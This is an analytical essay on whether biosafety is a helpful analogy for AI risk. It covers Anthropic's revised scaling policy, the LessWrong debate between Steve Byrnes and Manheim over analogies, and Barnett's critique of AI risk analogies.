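Anthropic did not present the change as a judgment on the biosafety comparison, but its first reason reflects a difference that may last. A model is much harder to classify than a familiar organism and is soon replaced by another. Better tests would help, but they would have to keep up with new models.

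The other two reasons concern missing institutions. Anthropic had promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, but came to think that pausing while less careful companies carried on might make the world less safe. The latest version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, still uses the levels to describe protections on existing models. For future models, it replaces fixed lists of safeguards, which the company found "overly rigid", with a requirement that developers make a strong argument that their systems are safe. Anthropic says it can't commit to following all of these recommendations alone, and would prefer outside bodies to judge every leading developer's arguments. Biological laboratories already have something like this, since the same regulators and funders usually oversee their domestic rivals, but Anthropic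 could not reproduce that oversight by itself when it copied the levels in 2023.

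## Can an analogy be good or bad as a whole?

Anthropic kept part of what it borrowed from biosafety and dropped the rest, for reasons specific to each part. A LessWrong commenter named Steve, almost certainly the AI safety researcher Steve Byrnes, thinks people should always judge each use of an analogy separately. His objection to *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* would stand even if all its claims about pathogens and AI were true.

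Steve wished that Manheim had just listed some differences between the two risks. To him, the title and introduction suggested adding up the similarities and subtracting the differences to get a "General Factor of Analogizability". The phrase plays on the general factor of intelligence, a single score derived from many mental tests. Steve thought no such score exists for a pair of things. A difference may or may not undermine a particular point that someone makes with an analogy, so he thought it made no sense to call a difference "compelling" by itself.

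Steve asked Manheim to consider whether the similarities between the two of them are more compelling than the differences. They are extremely alike in a conversation about anatomy across the animal kingdom, but probably quite different in one about films or exercise routines. Steve thinks the question is meaningless unless the topic of conversation determines which traits matter.

*Analogy Bank for AI Safety*, a forum post about how such arguments work, contains an example that supports him: AI, like cigarettes, might do more harm than good, so governments should regulate it as they regulate cigarettes. AI and cigarettes differ in almost every way, but a difference weakens this argument only if it affects the case for regulation.

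Steve's claim is a little too strong, because some overall verdicts make sense. Biologists can reasonably call mice a better model of the human body than fruit flies, even though fruit flies are better for some experiments because they breed so fast. Mice share a much more recent common ancestor with humans than fruit flies do, so mice and humans have many organs and genes in common, and one similarity between them makes others more likely. Pathogens and AI systems have no such common origin. Both can be hard to contain, but we can't infer from this whether quarantine would work on both. For this pair, people do have to check one inference at a time.

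### COVID-19 and the pandemic recipe

Steve worried about how readers would use the post. He invented two conversations in which someone makes a reasonable point with a biological example, and an opponent calls them an idiot and cites Manheim's post as proof that biorisk is nothing like AI.

In one conversation, the speaker argues that the world might badly under-invest in protection against AI catastrophes even after a "warning shot", a smaller disaster that reveals the danger. The speaker's example is COVID-19, which showed everyone how harmful pandemics are but, the speaker implies, did not lead to enough preparation for the next one.

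That premise is plausible. The AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra, in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, estimates existential risk at roughly 20–30% from AI and 1–3% from biology. She still advises many generalists in effective altruism to move from AI to biosecurity, partly because it is "a lot more neglected right now". Her advice is about where people in one movement should work, so it is weak evidence about government budgets.

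Most of the differences Manheim describes between biorisk and AI risk make the speaker's conclusion more likely. AI's wide attack surface gives governments more to protect. They also have far less experience with AI than with disease, and a government that neglects pandemics despite having a health ministry could easily neglect AI too. Only Manheim's figure for global health spending might help the opponent, since it seems to show that governments invest enough. But a country can spend heavily on ordinary medical care while doing little about the next pandemic.

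A better objection would come from outside the post. Some disasters have led to serious reform. Governments agreed on a maritime safety treaty less than two years after the *Titanic* sank, and the United States tightened its drug laws in 1962 after thalidomide caused severe birth defects abroad. A government could also reduce AI risk partly by restricting a handful of companies, which may be easier than maintaining vaccine factories for decades. These points would weaken a prediction that governments will under-invest in AI safety, but the speaker says only that under-investment is "not inconceivable", which one good example is enough to support.

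In the other conversation, the opponent first claims that all technology is always good, as is spreading knowledge, and that people should therefore make open-source superintelligence, which anybody could download and run, as soon as possible. The speaker asks what would happen if somebody published an illustrated recipe for a new pandemic that anyone could follow with widely available equipment, and advertised it on a billboard in Times Square.

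The recipe is a counterexample to the opponent's general rule that spreading knowledge is always good. If publishing the recipe would be wrong, the rule is false, and the argument for releasing superintelligence rests on a false premise. AI doesn't have to resemble a pathogen for this to work, just as penguins disprove the claim that all birds fly even if the conversation is about eagles.

But eagles do fly, and the recipe alone doesn't show that releasing superintelligence would be wrong. The opponent could instead claim that spreading knowledge is usually good and that superintelligence is no exception. The likeness between the recipe and the AI then starts to matter, because both could let a few people harm millions, and nobody could take either back after its release.

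Manheim's differences don't help the opponent here either, because a wide attack surface and weak institutions make the release of a dangerous AI system worse. The opponent should instead use a relevant difference that isn't one of Manheim's, which is that AI has many good uses, including in defence, while a pandemic recipe has almost none.

The opponent could also question whether anyone would use the recipe. Transformer quotes Manheim as saying that the first question people should ask about terrorism is "why there is so little of it". One reason may be that very few people want to cause mass death. But if ten million people saw the recipe on a billboard and one in a million was willing to follow it (both numbers are invented), there would be ten attempts.

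### The dispute over the title

Manheim replied that Steve was asking for a qualification the post already contained, and quoted his own conclusion, which allows for parallel approaches. He did not defend the opponent in either conversation. If he is right, anyone who cites the post to dismiss the COVID-19 argument is misusing it.

Manheim accepted that people could cite the title to make a misleading claim, and suggested two softer titles: "Biorisk is Often an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk" and "Biorisk is Misleading as a General Analogy for AI Risk". Steve thought both were improvements, but said the thesis sentence also weighs the differences against the similarities as if they could be added up. The post has kept its original title.

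In his main defence, Manheim agreed that ideal reasoners can separate similarities from differences, but said that people aren't doing so. In his experience, people either draw the comparison carefully and discuss the relevant differences, or draw a bad analogy.

Adding the word "often" would therefore have changed the substance of the claim as well as its tone. A claim that people often misuse an analogy is about its users, and it can be true or false even if there is no General Factor of Analogizability. Somebody could test it by collecting a hundred uses from speeches, reports and parliamentary hearings, and counting those in which a relevant difference defeats the conclusion. Manheim's three comparisons would help identify such uses, but they don't show how common they are. For that he relies on his own experience of these discussions.

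He also reworked Steve's illustration. If he had heard people say that anyone who dislikes Steve will probably dislike David, or that the two must agree on how to discuss AI risk because both are concerned about it, he would feel comfortable saying that Steve is, in general, an unhelpful analogue for David.

Both inferences are bad, but a listener can reject them without deciding how alike the two men are. Knowing the same person doesn't give two people similar personalities, and people who share a concern often disagree about how to discuss it. Manheim's general warning would help someone who kept hearing such remarks and had no time to answer each one, but it would also put them off sound comparisons, such as one between the two men's hearts.

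### When the differences strengthen the argument

Another commenter thought that Manheim, by setting out the similarities and then the differences, had proved the opposite of his title and shown biorisk to be an "extremely helpful (but not exact)" analogy. This objection has some merit, since the gaps in AI incident reporting are easier to notice when compared with a working system for diseases. But the example shows only that the comparison helps people who make it as carefully as Manheim does, and he had already called it a useful analytic tool.

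Another commenter concluded from the post that AI risk looks "at least as bad as bio risk", and in many ways much worse. If that is correct, some arguments from biology are stronger when applied to AI. For example, governments regulate laboratories even though the staff already have a personal motive to work safely. AI developers have less of that motive, so the case for regulating them is stronger.

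The claim that AI is worse than a pandemic can support an argument that people need protection, but not an argument that a particular protection will succeed. Quarantine can stop an outbreak because a pathogen travels in bodies that officials can keep apart, whereas a stolen AI model can cross a border over the internet. This difference is a reason to worry more about AI, because it makes AI harder to contain, but it also makes quarantine a poor model for containing it. Somebody who says "AI is worse than a pandemic, so we need at least what we have for pandemics" is treating an argument for protection as an argument that pandemic measures would work.

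### Comparisons that Manheim accepts and rejects

Later in the thread, Manheim agreed that people need analogies and gave three that he was happy with. He set them against two claims that he strongly opposes:

| Comparison | Manheim's view | What the two things share |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress is exponential, and COVID-19 showed the need to intervene early | Accepts | Rapid growth, which makes delay costly |
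| AI can proliferate as a technology, like nuclear weapons | Accepts | The ability to spread to new owners |
| Countries will pursue AI, like biological weapons, because it seems powerful, without appreciating the danger if it escapes control | Accepts | The attraction of power, and a danger that governments overlook |
| "AI poses uncontrollable risks like pathogens do" | Rejects | Being uncontrollable, for no stated reason |
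| "AI needs to be regulated the way biological pathogens are" | Rejects | Not stated |

Manheim objects that the comparisons he rejects ignore "all of the specifics". He can't be rejecting them just because they come from biology, since two of the comparisons he accepts do too.

A specific comparison can still be wrong, but people can check it. For the one about COVID-19, that means comparing how infections and AI grow. If infections double every three days, a ten-day delay leaves about ten times as many cases, because each infected person infects others. AI doesn't grow like that. Companies build better models by spending money on chips and research, and a late law doesn't cause more models the way a late lockdown causes more infections. Early action on AI may still be wise for other reasons, for example because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

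The claim about uncontrollable risks is hard to check, and its biology is doubtful, since people have controlled many pathogens and eradicated smallpox. The claim about regulation could mean licences, sealed buildings, incident reports or a treaty. It becomes useful when somebody picks one, for example by arguing that AI developers should report an escaped model promptly, as governments report unusual outbreaks, because early warning gives others time to protect themselves. A critic can then ask whether a company would report honestly.

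Steve had not written either of the rejected claims, but Manheim said he was concerned that Steve was suggesting them. The two men seem to disagree very little about individual sentences.

### Explaining AI risk to beginners

They did disagree about using the analogy with the public. One commenter accepted Manheim's point for technical discussions, but said a one-sentence comparison was the fastest way to get information across to a total amateur. The commenter guessed that the first four words of that sentence conveyed perhaps 30% of the case for AI risk.

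Manheim said he was arguing "exactly the opposite". He wrote that experts want to make comparisons carefully, and that people who explain AI risk to the public should by now stop using shortcuts that imply wrong and misleading things.

Steve replied that nobody can do without analogies. He cited a book, very probably *Surfaces and Essences* by Douglas Hofstadter and Emmanuel Sander, which argues that people can't communicate, or even think, without them. The Brooklyn Rail's 2013 review quotes the book's central thesis that spotting analogies "pervades every moment of our thought". In *Presidential Lectures*, Hofstadter objects even to treating analogy-making as "a special variety of reasoning", because he thinks this understates its importance.

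Steve applied the idea to plain sentences. A listener who hears that AI runs on computer chips will think of other things that run on chips, and those comparisons will help in some ways and mislead in others. Even the word "system" has this effect. Steve offered to find the misleading analogies in an introduction to AI risk if Manheim would name one he endorsed.

Hofstadter and Sander's thesis is too general to settle whether an analogy can be good or bad as a whole. If every sentence depends on analogy, that dependence can't make one explanation better than another. Explanations differ in how much a listener will wrongly add. "Pathogen" suggests infection, spread from person to person, and perhaps a vaccine, while "system" suggests rather little. stepanlos, who had read the biosafety manual closely, still treated a model's ability to copy itself as the equivalent of infectivity, and a beginner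 is less likely to notice the problem with that comparison.

Steve's own example of a good explanation avoids most of this danger. The speaker starts by saying that governments can happily let millions of hobbyists experiment with new programming languages, but not with new viruses or ways of enriching uranium, and then offers to explain why AI belongs with the viruses and the uranium. The comparison introduces the speaker's claim, but the speaker still has to argue for it, whereas someone using a slogan leaves the argument out.

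Nobody in the thread offered evidence about what beginners believe after hearing the comparison. A researcher could test this fairly easily by telling one group that AI is like an engineered virus, giving another group a plain description of the risks, and asking both whether an AI system that can't copy itself could still be dangerous.

### Barnett's case against AI analogies

Manheim had previously taken the opposite side in an argument about analogies. In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, published four months before Manheim's post, Barnett (2024) listed ten comparisons, including Carlsmith's engineered virus, and complained that people often mistake such comparisons for arguments. In his view, listeners learn almost nothing important from them about how real AI systems work, but feel that they have a model of one.

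Barnett's main complaint is that people choose analogies selectively. Cotra compared training an AI to raising a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but could tear off its owner's face as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee analogy shows an AI system could turn out dangerous, but he sees no reason to think it shows this is likely. The engineered virus analogy has the same weakness, because baker's yeast also copies itself and nobody uses it to warn people about AI.

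Barnett doesn't object to analogies that only explain a concept or describe how somebody pictures it. People also use some analogies as evidence, by placing AI in a group of similar cases and asking how often those cases went badly. Barnett wants them to search for every relevant case before they work out a rate. In Steve's COVID-19 example, they would also have to count the *Titanic* and thalidomide. Otherwise, Barnett recommends detailed arguments about AI itself.

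Manheim replied the next day that Barnett had no real alternative to offer. He argued that nobody can examine the AI systems because they don't exist yet, and that people are still trying to find out which intuitions they share. Barnett had called his own expectations a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends", and Manheim pointed out that "straightforward" is a metaphor too. Because Barnett gave neither an explicit model nor concrete predictions, Manheim called the result "reasoning by analogy with extra steps", and argued that an open analogy at least makes the argument clear. He conceded that analogies can be slippery and thought concrete predictions would improve them.

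The two positions are mostly consistent. In January, Manheim defended analogies as a way for people to compare their guesses about future technology in a discussion where others can respond. In May, he attacked vague comparisons used to explain AI to the public or to justify policy. The subject had also changed. There is less need to guess from biology about whether a country requires AI companies to report incidents, which anyone can look up, than about a superintelligence that nobody can inspect because it doesn't exist.

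The two posts are less consistent about how to explain AI to the public. Manheim told Barnett that ordinary human reasoning is rooted in metaphor, and Steve later made a similar point to Manheim. Manheim also criticised Barnett for rejecting one way of discussing AI without providing a better one, but he did not provide a replacement either when he asked people to stop using shortcuts with the public.

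Chris Leong, who also joined the discussion of Barnett's post, argued that most people need something concrete, so a writer should offer two plausible analogies and explain where AI falls between them. This approach might have suited both men. For example, a beginner might hear that a leaked AI model is like an escaped virus because nobody can call it back, and like stolen software because it does nothing until somebody runs it.
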